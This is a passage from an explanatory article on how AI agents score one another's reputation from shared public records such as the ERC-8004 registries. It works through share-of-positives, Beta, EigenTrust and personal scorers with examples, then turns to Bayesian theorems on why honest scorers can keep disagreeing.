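# When autonomous agents disagree about whom to trust from shared evidence

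## What does it mean to disagree about trust when everyone reads the same record?

Trust and reputation systems help people or software decide whether to deal with a stranger, using evidence of how that stranger treated others. Online marketplaces such as eBay have run them since the 1990s, and file-sharing networks later built their own. Developers are now building them for AI agents, which are programs, usually driven by a language model, that find, hire and pay other programs with little human supervision. Some of these systems collect the evidence in a public log but leave each participant to work out what it is worth, so two honest participants can read the same log and reach opposite conclusions about the same stranger.

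In a hypothetical case, a translation agent has four ratings in a public log, all 100 out of 100 and all from one customer. Two other agents will each hire it only if it scores at least 90. One averages the ratings, gets 100 and hires the translator. The other uses *Reputation formula (v1.3)*, which the blockchain-infrastructure company Quicknode publishes for its directory of AI agents. That formula takes into account how many different customers gave the ratings. It scores the translator at 82, so the second agent declines. Both agents had access to the same evidence, and neither made a mistake.

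The log in this case is a *record*, a public list of past dealings, ratings or payments that every agent can read. The agents that consult it are *readers*, and the translator is their *target*. The customer is a *rater*, an identity that has written feedback about a target into the record. One party can run many identities. A *scorer* is the method a reader uses to turn the record into a score, and a *verdict* is the reader's resulting decision, such as to deal, refuse or ask for more evidence.

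*Reputation* is what the record suggests about a target's past conduct, while *trust* is a reader's willingness to depend on a target that could let it down. A reader may sensibly trust an agent with no reputation if little is at stake, and refuse one with an excellent reputation if a failure would be ruinous.

### A record that leaves scoring to its readers

The clearest current example of this design is ERC-8004, a standard for registries of AI agents on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single operator can secretly edit it. The registries went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, about four days later. An Identity Registry gives each agent a number, and a Reputation Registry collects feedback about it. The standard also describes a Validation Registry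 for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found none operating on those three blockchains by mid-May.

According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, a feedback entry identifies its target by number and its rater by blockchain account address. The contract (the blockchain program that runs the registry) takes that address from whoever sends the transaction, so nobody can write under another account's address without its key. The rating is a whole number plus a count of decimal places, so 9977 with two decimals means 99.77. Two free-text tags name what the number measures. The rater may add the address of the service it used, a link to a longer file and a digital fingerprint of that file. The rater can later revoke the entry, which marks it as revoked but doesn't delete it.

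Anyone may write an entry except the target's owner and the operators the owner has authorised. An entry's number field can hold almost any kind of measurement. The examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* include a quality rating of 87 out of 100, a response time of 560 milliseconds, revenue of 560 dollars, and a 1 to show that the service answered.

What the contract does not hold is a score. A reader that wants one can call a function named getSummary, and it has to supply a target, a list of raters and, if it wishes, tags to filter by. The function returns the number of matching entries and their average, leaving out revoked ones. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Xiong and colleagues use, the score of target *a* is

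S(a; C, T) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

where C is the caller's list of raters, T is its choice of tags, and v₁ to vₙ are the ratings that pass both filters. There is no S(a) on its own. Someone has to fill in C and T first, and two readers who fill them in differently are averaging different sets of ratings.

The rater list passed to getSummary must not be empty. docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation of a software library for the standard, says this rule is meant to protect against spam and fake identities. The rule makes a reader name raters but doesn't force the reader to choose among them, because another function, getClients, returns every address that has ever rated the target, and a caller can pass the full list to getSummary. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, used both functions to collect reputation data on the first 10,000 registered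 agents.

Earlier drafts left readers with less to decide. In the first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the target authorised a client to rate it when it accepted the client's job. The blockchain recorded only that authorisation, and the client kept the ratings in its own file. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site moved the ratings onto the blockchain as scores from 0 to 100. It still required the target's signed permission, and it made the rater list in getSummary optional. The version that went live in January 2026 has no fixed scale and makes the rater list compulsory. It also has no permission step. The feedback call that Quicknode documents takes eight inputs, and none of them is an authorisation. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, where developers discussed the drafts, one contributor had asked to remove that step, arguing that it discouraged feedback without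 stopping fake identities.

Without the permission requirement, a target no longer has a say in who rates it, which helps unhappy customers. But removing the scale made scores harder to interpret. Under the later draft, two readers could at least agree that 80 meant 80 out of 100, whereas now they also have to work out the scale themselves.

The first draft anticipated a range of specialised scoring services, and Ethereum's later draft describes the protocol's contribution as public signals in a common format, on which other parties build reputation systems. Divergence, meaning a difference in scores, rankings or verdicts between scorers that read the same record, is therefore an expected result of the design rather than an oversight.

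### From record to verdict

A reader has to choose which entries count, decide how much weight each rater gets, combine the weighted entries into a score, and compare the score with a threshold. Two readers can differ at any of these steps.

Readers first choose which entries to count, and that choice strongly affects the score they reach. Quicknode gives the example of a code-writing agent that scores 90 on quality and 40 on cost. A reader that filters for quality sees 90, and one that averages everything sees 65. Quicknode's own scorer accepts only tags on a fixed list and drops any value outside 0 to 100. The list includes response time, so under the published rules a response of 560 milliseconds is dropped, one of 90 milliseconds counts as 90 points, and one of 20 milliseconds counts as only 20, even though it is much faster. Another reader could reasonably leave response times out of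 a quality score.

Readers also differ in how they treat revoked entries. The getSummary function ignores them, whereas Quicknode lowers a target's score as the share of revoked entries rises. The penalty is the same whether a rater withdraws undeserved praise or a mistaken complaint.

Readers may also not see quite the same entries, for a technical reason. According to Xiong and colleagues, the contract stores the rating, the tags and the revocation mark, but puts the link to the longer file only in the blockchain's event log. Other contracts therefore cannot read the link, while an ordinary program reading the log can. If the file is on a normal web server, it may be gone by the time a second program looks for it.

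Sometimes two scorers disagree because they use different evidence. In *Two Trust Models*, an AI agent that blogs as kai-familiar (2026) reported receiving scores of 100 and 0 on the same day on the social network Nostr. One scorer used signed statements about the agent's work and the other used who follows whom, both of which are part of the network's public data.

Readers also have to decide how much weight to give each rater. Suppose one customer has left nine ratings of 100 and another has left a single 0. The average is 90 if every entry counts equally and 50 if every rater does. Many readers will also want to discount raters they know nothing about. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) describes a contract that has its own set of trusted raters and may cap or ignore entries that depart from its required format. SATI's guide suggests a looser approach, in which a reader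 might rely on one monitoring service for whether an agent's service is reachable and on other raters for other matters. These choices can greatly change the result, since a single address wrote 645 of the 980 entries in Liu's data.

Then the reader has to combine the ratings. If four ratings are 95 and one is 10, the mean is 78 and the median, or middle value, is 95. A reader that uses the mean treats the low rating as evidence about the target, while one that uses the median treats it as noise unless more low ratings appear. Neither can tell from the record which of them is right, because a lone 10 could come from a malicious rater or from the only customer with a difficult job.

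Quicknode's scorer combines different kinds of evidence as well as different ratings. On a network without a Validation Registry it mixes three sub-scores: the average rating, the number of distinct raters as a percentage of entries, and the percentage of entries that nobody has revoked. The translator with four perfect ratings from one customer gets 100, 25 and 100 on these, so its total is

0.5882 × 100 + 0.2353 × 25 + 0.1765 × 100 ≈ 82.

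The 18 points it loses reflect the designer's judgement, built into the weights, about how suspicious a single enthusiastic customer is, not the quality of its translations. A different designer could have deducted 5 points or 50.

Readers who agree on every earlier step can still disagree at the last one, which is the threshold for dealing with the target. Suppose a reader gains *g* if the target delivers, loses *l* if it does not, and believes it will deliver with probability *p*. The reader can expect to gain from dealing when *p* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). That threshold is 0.5 for a reader that stands to gain 1 and lose 1, and 0.9 for one that stands to gain 1 and lose 9. If both put the probability at 0.82, the first should deal and the second should not.

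That calculation needs a probability, but Quicknode's formula doesn't tie a score of 82 to an 82 per cent chance of good service, so a reader has to supply the connection itself or guess. The score also sets no limit on how much to risk, which is why *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, criticises buyers that turn a reputation score straight into a payment.

### Numbers, rankings and verdicts

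Scorers can disagree in several ways, some of which matter much more than others. Suppose a second translator enters the market with forty ratings from forty different customers. The ratings range from 80 to 95 and average 88, and nobody has revoked any.

| Target | Plain average | Quicknode's formula |
|---|---|---|
| First translator: four ratings of 100 from one rater | 100 | 82 |
| Second translator: forty ratings averaging 88 from forty raters | 88 | 93 |

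The scorers give different numbers in both rows, but that alone need not mean much. If one scorer reported 88 out of 100 and another reported 4.4 out of 5, they would agree exactly and differ only in the scale they used.

They also rank the translators differently, which no change of scale can explain. The plain average puts the first translator on top, and Quicknode's formula puts the second on top. Only the ranking matters to a reader that intends to hire exactly one translator.

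Whether the two scorers reach different verdicts depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 80, both translators pass under both scorers, so the differences in score and ranking don't affect the verdicts. At 90, only the first translator passes under the plain average, and only the second passes under Quicknode's formula. A comparison that reports only the gap between two scorers' numbers can therefore mislead. An 18-point gap may be harmless, while a one-point gap may decide whether an agent gets any work if the scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold that many readers share.

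Two readers can also reach different verdicts from the same score for reasons other than differing stakes. Quicknode attaches a confidence level to each score and advises readers to ignore any score based on fewer than five interactions. The first translator has only four. A reader that looks only at its score of 82 will turn it away, which can keep a newcomer from getting started at all. A reader that follows the advice will treat the score as inconclusive and may ask for more evidence or offer a small trial job.

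### One score for everybody, or one for each reader

The plain average over all raters and Quicknode's composite are both *global scores*, meaning that everyone who asks about a target gets the same answer. Quicknode publishes its formula so that anyone can recompute a score from the raw entries, and it treats any mismatch as a bug. Readers can therefore agree on what the formula yields and still disagree about whether to use it. Quicknode itself describes the score as its own interpretation and says another service could weight the same events differently and get a different number.

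A *personal score* depends on the reader, usually on that reader's past dealings. Suppose two readers use getSummary, and each lists only raters it has had good dealings with. The first reader's raters gave the target 95, and the second reader's raters gave it 40. The scores differ by 55 points even though both readers used the same record and method. One company in the *ERC-8004* thread proposed taking this further by having each agent form its own opinion from the shared evidence and extend trust along chains of acquaintance, so that an unknown agent becomes credible because a trusted partner already trusts it.

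A score is personal if it depends on who is reading it. A marketplace that approves fifty raters and shows every visitor the average of their ratings has a global score, however selective it was in approving them.

A reader with no past dealings has nothing to build a personal score from, so it must start from a *seed set*, a group of identities that it trusts for some other reason. A newcomer can use a global score immediately, but anyone who finds a way to inflate that score inflates it for every reader that relies on it.

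The two kinds of score also call for different reactions to disagreement. If personal scores of 95 and 40 come from different circles of acquaintance, there may be nothing to correct, because the target may have served one circle well and the other badly. Two global scores of 95 and 40 for the same target are harder to dismiss. Global scores don't depend on who is asking, so the gap must come from the scorers. To decide which score to believe, a reader has to compare how each scorer chose, weighted and combined the entries.

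## How do the main scoring methods turn a record into a decision?

Readers mostly score a record in one of four ways. The simplest is to take the share of ratings that are positive. The Beta reputation system estimates how likely the target is to behave well next time. EigenTrust gives more weight to raters that other trusted raters vouch for, and personal scorers count only raters that the reader can reach through its own dealings. Beta and EigenTrust date from 2002 and 2003, but *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still used both as baselines for testing a new way of weighing the answers of language-model agents.

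These methods can give very different results from the same record. In an invented example, the record lists every dealing as a success or a failure. Agent X has 40 successes from three months ago and 5 failures from this week. Y has 6 successes, all from this week. Z has 100 successes from this week, but they all come from raters that the agent reading the record has no link to, either directly or through anyone it has dealt with. The reading agent can see Z's ratings, but its own experience gives it no reason to believe them. It will deal with any target that scores at least 0.8.

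### The share of positive ratings

If a target has r positive ratings and s negative ones, its share is r / (r + s). X gets 40/45, or 0.89, while Y and Z both get 1. The reader admits all three.

eBay presents its sellers this way. According to eBay's *Seller ratings*, a score of 99.5% means that 99.5% of the buyers who left feedback had a positive experience, and a number beside the seller's name shows how many buyers that was. eBay used to add ratings up instead. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, describe an eBay score that was the sum of ratings of +1, 0 and −1 over six months. On that method X would score 35, Y 6 and Z 100, which puts X well ahead of Y even though Y has never failed anyone.

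Even a formula this simple requires a choice about how to count neutral reviews. Catawiki's *How is my feedback score calculated?* gives the example of a seller with 142 positive, 13 negative and 17 neutral reviews. The auction site ignores neutral reviews, so the seller gets 91.6%. If each neutral review counted as half a success, the score would be 87.5%, and if each counted as a failure, it would be 82.6%. A reader that requires at least 90% would accept this seller only under Catawiki's rule.

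eBay's percentage also ignores neutral ratings, according to Web Retailer's *eBay Feedback*, along with repeat purchases by the same buyer in the same week and anything more than twelve months old. The cut-off date is an abrupt way of discounting old evidence. If X's successes were thirteen months old rather than three, its share would be 0 out of 5.

The main weakness of a share is that one success out of one gets the same perfect score as Z's hundred out of a hundred. Catawiki hides a seller's score until the seller has at least five ratings, and eBay shows the number of raters next to the score. People can judge the two numbers together, but a program needs a rule for combining them.

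### The Beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, supplied such a rule by borrowing a standard result from statistics. Their method assumes that the target has some unknown probability p of satisfying its next customer. Before looking at the record, the reader treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After r successes and s failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. That curve is a Beta distribution with parameters a = r + 1 and b = s + 1, and the score is its mean:

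score = a / (a + b) = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, every target starts with two imaginary ratings, one good and one bad. A target with no real ratings scores 0.5, and a single success raises it only to 0.67. X scores 0.87 (41/47), Y scores 0.88 (7/8), and Z scores 0.99 (101/102). The reader still admits all three, but Y has lost nearly all of its lead over X.

The mean does not show how much evidence it is based on. For X, the Beta distribution gives a 92 per cent chance that the true probability of success is above 0.8. For Y the chance is only 79 per cent, because with just six ratings, luck can have a large effect on the mean. A reader that requires a 90 per cent chance should therefore accept X and refuse Y, even though Y's mean is slightly higher.

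A rating can be split, so a half-satisfied customer can add 0.5 to r and 0.5 to s. Jøsang and Ismail also let a rating's weight depend on the size of the deal, so that a string of tiny deals doesn't outweigh one large one.

The statistics are sound, but Jøsang and Ismail assume that ratings are independent of one another and that no agent can change its identity, which may not hold in an open record. The formula also combines everything a target does into one score. If X's five failures all involved legal contracts, they may matter little to a reader that wants a menu translated. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) therefore argues that agents need a separate score for each skill.

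### Forgetting old evidence

The Beta formula also assumes that p stays the same over time, which looks doubtful for X. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is forgetting. They multiply each rating by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, once for every later rating:

r = r₁λⁿ⁻¹ + r₂λⁿ⁻² + … + rₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the positive parts of the target's n ratings, from oldest to newest, and the negative parts are treated the same way. Every rating keeps its full weight if λ is 1, and only the latest counts if λ is 0. The reader doesn't need to store old ratings, because multiplying its running totals by λ before adding each new rating gives the same result.

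Other scorers base forgetting on elapsed time. If a rating loses half its weight every month, X's three-month-old successes each count one eighth, so the forty of them count as 5. X's score becomes (5 + 1) / (5 + 5 + 2), or 0.50, and the reader now rejects X. Y and Z keep their scores because all their ratings are new. X's new score is much too high if X has broken for good, and too low if X had one unlucky week.

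Forgetting also limits how high a score can go. With λ at 0.9, an endless run of perfect ratings never adds up to more than 10, so the mean can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes language-model agents that negotiate repeatedly and keep Beta scores of one another, which stay between 1/12 and 11/12. A reader that used the same scoring method with a threshold of 0.95 would refuse everybody, however good their records.

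Scorers that discount old ratings can disagree most about an agent that has been idle. Suppose a target has 9 successes and 1 failure, which gives it a Beta mean of 0.83, and then does nothing for three months. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, its score doesn't change, because old ratings lose weight only when new ones arrive. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, shrinks a and b in the same proportion as time passes. The mean stays at 0.83 but rests on less evidence. If the weights have fallen to one eighth, a single new failure lowers it to 0.50. With the same fading, a scorer that reduces the weight of the real ratings but leaves the two imaginary ones at full strength gives 0.65 before any new rating arrives. At a threshold of 0.8, that scorer rejects the idle agent, while the other two accept it.

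### Shrinking thin evidence towards neutral

The two imaginary ratings already pull short records towards 0.5, and some designers want a stronger pull. One way to get it is to mix the Beta mean m with the neutral value:

score = c × m + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n / (n + k)

Here n is the amount of evidence, and k sets how much evidence is needed before the score depends mainly on the record. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with k = 3, alongside forgetting, in Cairn, a shared rating service for AI agents.

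Without forgetting, the formula gives X 0.85, Y 0.75 and Z 0.98. Now only Y fails, purely because its record is short. The choice of scorer greatly affects newcomers like Y. An agent with no failures needs one success to reach 0.8 under the plain share, three under the Beta mean and nine with this extra shrinkage.

### EigenTrust

All the calculations so far count a rating the same whoever wrote it. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) wanted to change that for file-sharing networks, where anonymous computers, called peers, were passing off corrupted files as genuine. They reasoned that a peer that supplies good files is also likely to rate other peers honestly. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but a peer can supply good files and still give false ratings.

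EigenTrust starts with each rater's own experience. For rater i and target j, let sᵢⱼ be the number of satisfactory dealings minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. The algorithm replaces negative values with zero and divides by the rater's total:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0)

Each rater's values now add up to 1, so a rater can't gain influence by giving more or higher ratings. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information. A peer that cheated the rater and a peer the rater has never met both get zero. Equal values for two peers mean only that the rater finds them equally good, and both may be mediocre. Less obviously, a rater with wide experience gives each peer a smaller value. A rater that has dealt well with one peer gives it 1, while a rater that has dealt equally well with a hundred peers gives each of them 0.01.

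The next step is to combine the raters' opinions, giving more weight to raters that themselves score well. That sounds circular, since every score depends on other scores, but repeated calculation resolves it. One way to picture the process is to imagine someone wandering through the network, moving from peer i to peer j with probability cᵢⱼ. A peer's score is the share of time the wanderer spends there in the long run. A group of peers that rate only one another would trap the wanderer, so with probability a at each step the wanderer jumps back to the seed set, the peers that the network trusts from the start. The scores then satisfy

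t = (1 − a)C′t + ap

where t is the list of scores and C′ is the table of c values, arranged so that each peer collects trust from its raters. The list p divides the starting trust among the seeds, and a is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the a in the Beta formula. If a peer has no positive experience of anyone, the algorithm fills in p as its opinion. The calculation begins with t equal to p and applies the right-hand side again and again until the scores stop moving. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers this took fewer than ten rounds.

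Peers could lie about their own scores, so Kamvar and colleagues have several other peers compute each peer's score, with a majority vote settling any conflict. In their simulations, the method sharply reduced bad downloads, even under some kinds of organised attack.

The seed set can decide the outcome on its own. Take four agents, A, B, C and D. A and B rate only each other, and so do C and D, and all the ratings are good. If p gives every agent an equal share, every agent scores 0.25. Now put all of p on A, with a at 0.2. The scores of A and B must satisfy

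t(A) = 0.8 × t(B) + 0.2 and t(B) = 0.8 × t(A)

If all the trust starts on A, the first round gives A 0.2 and B 0.8, and the second gives A 0.84 and B 0.16. The swings get smaller until A settles at 0.56 and B at 0.44. C and D get nothing because no trust reaches them. If p is on C instead, C settles at 0.56 and D at 0.44, and A and B get nothing. Two readers who agree on every rating, the formula and the value of a could therefore still have no trusted agent in common if they choose p differently.

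Dropping the seed set would not help either. When a is zero, the equation accepts any division of trust between the two pairs, so the record does not determine a single answer. Kamvar and colleagues advise choosing very few seeds, such as the network's designers, and making sure that none belongs to a colluding group. They left how to choose them to later research. That may be good enough for a file-sharing network with known founders, but a public registry open to everyone has no obvious equivalent. If each reader chooses its own p, EigenTrust produces a personal score instead of a global one.

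Ethereum's agent registries leave it to outside services to rate the raters, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such service existed yet when they studied the registries in 2026.

EigenTrust scores also need a different kind of threshold. They add up to 1 across the network, so in a network of 1,000 agents the average score is 0.001 and a threshold of 0.8 would exclude practically everyone. A reader can instead rank the targets or compare each one with the average. The scale also causes problems when designers combine EigenTrust with other scores. Johnson sets an agent's voting weight at γr + (1 − γ)t, where r is its Beta mean, t is its EigenTrust score and γ lies between 0 and 1. With the 100 agents in Johnson's simulation, t averages 0.01, while any agent with more successes than failures has r above 0.5. Taken literally, the formula gives EigenTrust almost no influence even when γ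 is one half.

The totals for X, Y and Z are not enough to compute an EigenTrust score, because the algorithm also requires a record of who rated whom. If no chain of good ratings leads from the seed set to Z's raters, Z gets a score of zero despite its hundred successes.

### Personal scorers

A personal scorer begins with the reader's own dealings and works outwards. EigenTrust contains a simple version, which Kamvar and colleagues describe as a peer asking its friends. Reader i computes its trust in target k as

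tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼcⱼₖ

The reader weights each acquaintance's opinion of the target by how much it trusts that acquaintance. Say the reader has dealt with two agents, P and Q, and divides its trust between them as 0.75 and 0.25. P has had mostly good dealings with X and places 0.4 of its trust in X. Q places 0.8 of its trust in Y. X then scores 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, and Y scores 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Z scores zero because neither P nor Q has dealt with Z or its raters. Like all EigenTrust values, these scores are relative, so a fixed threshold such as 0.8 would be meaningless. If the reader accepts any score above zero, it admits X and Y and refuses Z.

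Jøsang and Ismail offer another way to do this. They discount each rating according to what is known about its rater. If the reader has had r good and s bad dealings with a rater, one positive rating from that rater counts as

2r / (2r + 3s + 6)

of a full rating. A rating from an agent with five good dealings and no bad ones counts 0.63. With three good and three bad it counts 0.29, and if the reader knows nothing about the rater it counts zero. Z's hundred successes then vanish from the calculation and Z stays at the neutral 0.5. A reader with a threshold of 0.8 refuses Z either way. But 0.5 marks Z as unknown, whereas in EigenTrust's version Z has the same zero as a known cheat, which matters to any reader willing to offer strangers a trial.

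The result also depends on how far the reader searches for raters. Including friends of friends adds raters, but the reader knows less about them the further out they are. Some personal scorers also use maximum-flow calculations to cap how much trust can pass through each link. Kamvar and colleagues suggest a milder compromise, in which a peer mixes the global score with its own experience, so it can avoid a partner that treated it badly but treats everyone else well.

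FIRE, the model that Huynh and colleagues built, mixes sources more thoroughly. It combines the reader's own experience, reports from witnesses, rules about roles (for instance, that agents with the same owner trust one another) and references that the target itself supplies. To find witnesses, the reader asks a few acquaintances, who either report their own dealings with the target or name others to ask, up to a fixed number of steps. Each source yields a score from −1 to 1 and a reliability from 0 to 1. For the sources based on ratings, the score is an average in which older ratings fade, and reliability rises with the amount of evidence and falls when the ratings conflict. The final score is

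T = Σ wₖTₖ / Σ wₖ

where Tₖ is the score from source k, and its weight wₖ is the source's reliability multiplied by an importance that the user sets. Suppose a reader's own dealings give a target 0.2 with reliability 0.9, and the target's references give it 1 with reliability 0.3. If both sources are equally important, the result is (0.18 + 0.30) / 1.2, or 0.4. A second reader that has never dealt with the target and has only the references gets 1.

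In a simulated market with 100 providers and 500 customers, Huynh and colleagues found that customers using references did better after five dealings than customers relying on their own experience did after more than a hundred. The simulation assumed that every agent reported honestly, so the result doesn't show how much to rely on references among strangers who might lie. Huynh and colleagues also expect references to flatter targets, because targets choose which ones to show.

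Designers of language-model agents have adopted the same mixture. The agents in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) keep Beta counts from their own checks of one another's output, and add witness reports after judging how credible the witnesses are.

### Which agents the reader accepts

The table shows these methods applied to X, Y and Z. All the scorers use the 0.8 threshold except the personal scorer, which accepts any reachable support.

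| Scorer | X | Y | Z | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successes | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | X, Y, Z |
| Beta mean | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.99 | X, Y, Z |
| Beta mean, old ratings count one eighth | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | Y, Z |
| Beta mean with extra shrinkage (k = 3) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.98 | X, Z |
| Personal score through P and Q | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | X, Y |

Every target fails under exactly one scorer. X fails because of its recent trouble, Y because of its short history, and Z because of the agents it associates with. Each concern is reasonable, and a reader can't tell from the record which one is justified in this case. The scorers disagree less when the reader needs only one agent. All three Beta scorers rank Z first, the share leaves Y and Z tied, and the personal scorer picks X.

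The decision can also be a yes with conditions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that low-trust agents work under spending caps and mandatory oversight. A reader could hire Y on those terms, which would also add a rating to Y's short record.

Always hiring the top scorer can concentrate the work on one agent. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers, with each download coming from the highest-scoring peer that offered the file. One peer ended up handling almost every download it could supply, and it was a different peer in every run, so its lead owed more to early luck than to quality. They preferred to choose at random, with probabilities in proportion to the scores and a 10 per cent chance reserved for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could get started. The busiest peer then handled about 8 per cent of downloads. If a reader applied the same kind of lottery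 to the Beta scores with forgetting, X would still get about a fifth of the jobs, whereas a reader who applied a threshold of 0.8 to those scores would never hire it.

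## Why can honest scorers keep disagreeing as evidence grows?

The scorers that split over X, Y and Z had at most a hundred ratings for each agent. Two well-known theorems seem to imply that a longer record would bring them together. Both are about Bayesian readers, which start with a set of probabilities (the prior) and revise them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. The Beta scorer works this way, but a plain share and EigenTrust don't, so the theorems don't apply to them.

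### Two theorems that predict agreement

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have seen different evidence.

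The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge between the two people. This includes the first person's probability, q₁, so that person would hold q₁ after any observation consistent with the common knowledge. The average over those observations is therefore also q₁, and the same reasoning for the second person gives q₂. Both averages are the probability of the same event, given the same common knowledge and computed from the same prior, so q₁ and q₂ must be equal.

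Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people with a uniform prior each toss it once, and one gets heads and the other tails. The first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second at 1/3. Once they share these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that each tosses the coin four times, and one gets three heads and the other gets one. Their figures are again 2/3 and 1/3, but if neither knows how many tosses the other made, neither can work out the other's evidence from the figure. They have to keep revising and announcing new figures, and the theorem implies that they do this until the figures match. Two agents that exchange only their scores are in the same position.

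Two scorers can know each other's figures and still disagree. Aumann gives a case in which one person's figure is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. They can still differ because the second person is unsure whether the first knows the second's figure.

A public record gives its readers the same evidence, so the common prior is the harder assumption to meet. That prior has to cover how common honest targets are and how honest and dishonest targets get their ratings. The economist John Harsanyi held that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against that view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. Two developers who have never met have even less reason to start their scorers from the same prior.

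Blackwell and Dubins (1962) did not assume a common prior. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, their theorem covers agents that have different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. That is much closer to the position of readers of a public record. The agents' predictions of future data converge if neither rules out anything the other considers possible.

In QuantEcon's example of two Beta scorers, the sceptic starts with one imaginary good rating and eight bad ones, and the optimist starts with eight good and one bad, so their first scores are 0.11 and 0.89. After n real ratings, the gap between them is 7/(n + 9), whatever those ratings are. The gap is 0.05 after 131 ratings and about 0.01 after 600.

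Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that rationality doesn't require the proviso and that the proviso assumes a great deal of agreement at the outset. If a reader assigns zero probability to forty customers being one party, no number of ratings from them will change its mind. Convergence also has probability 1 only according to the agents' own beliefs, so they expect to converge, but the data they actually get may not lead them to.

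A more basic limit for anyone scoring reputation is that the data in a record are ratings, so the theorem guarantees only that readers will come to agree about future ratings. A reader usually wants to know something else, such as whether the target is honest.

### A thousand ratings and two opposite certainties

Suppose a target has 1,000 ratings, 900 of them positive, and two readers have different but reasonable expectations about ratings. Reader 1 expects honest targets to get 90% positive ratings and manipulators to get 60%, because people who have been cheated complain. Reader 2 expects honest targets to get only 75%, because customers are hard to please, and manipulators to get 90%, because they buy ratings.

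Each reader can add up how strongly the ratings favour honesty. A positive rating contributes the logarithm of its probability under honesty divided by its probability under manipulation, and a negative rating does the same with the remaining probabilities. The totals are

Reader 1: 900 × ln(0.90/0.60) + 100 × ln(0.10/0.40) ≈ 364.9 − 138.6 ≈ +226

Reader 2: 900 × ln(0.75/0.90) + 100 × ln(0.25/0.10) ≈ −164.1 + 91.6 ≈ −72

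The ratings multiply the odds of honesty by about 10⁹⁸ for Reader 1 and divide them by about 3 × 10³¹ for Reader 2. The two readers become practically certain of opposite conclusions, and no prior that anyone would hold in practice could reverse either one.

More evidence makes the disagreement worse. If both start at even odds and see ten ratings, nine of them positive, Reader 1 puts the probability of honesty at 0.91 and Reader 2 puts it at 0.33. After a hundred ratings in the same proportion, Reader 1's probability is above 0.999999 and Reader 2's is 0.0007.

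Yet both readers expect the next rating to be positive with probability 0.9. Neither has any reason in the record to doubt its assumptions, since 90% is exactly the share of positives that Reader 1 expects from an honest target and Reader 2 expects from a manipulator. With 800 positives out of 1,000, both would conclude that the target is honest, even though neither expects 80% from any target. They reach the same conclusion only when the share of positives is between about 77% and 83%.

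Suppose one reader starts out at least as confident of a claim as another. By Nielsen and Stewart's general rule, shared evidence pushes them further apart exactly when it supports the claim on the first reader's assumptions and counts against it on the second's. In one of their examples, adapted here to ratings, two readers both put the probability that a target is good at 0.5. One is 90% sure that a certain rater tells the truth, and the other is 90% sure that the rater always reports the opposite. A single positive rating from that rater moves the first reader to 0.9 and the second to 0.1.

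The readers could settle the matter if they had a list of targets later exposed as manipulators. They could then check whether those targets had been getting 60% positive ratings or 90%, which they can't learn from more ratings of the same target.

### Readers who are almost sure what ratings mean

These two readers have very different models and hold them with complete confidence, whereas we would expect sensible readers to have similar models and allow for some error in them. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) finds that agreement can still fail in that case.

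In Acemoglu and colleagues' setup, translated into ratings, a target is either honest or a manipulator, and two readers see the same endless sequence of positive and negative ratings. In the standard model, each reader knows exactly what share of ratings is positive for each kind of target. Here, each reader instead has a probability distribution over that share, with density f_H for honest targets and f_M for manipulators. Both densities are positive everywhere, so the reader considers every share possible, even if unlikely, for both kinds of target.

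After endlessly many ratings a reader knows the long-run share of positives, ρ, exactly. If its prior probability of honesty is h, its final probability is

1 / (1 + ((1 − h) / h) × f_M(ρ) / f_H(ρ))

Sampling noise has vanished by this point, but doubt about what ρ means remains. Further ratings can't reduce that doubt, so the prior h never drops out of the formula.

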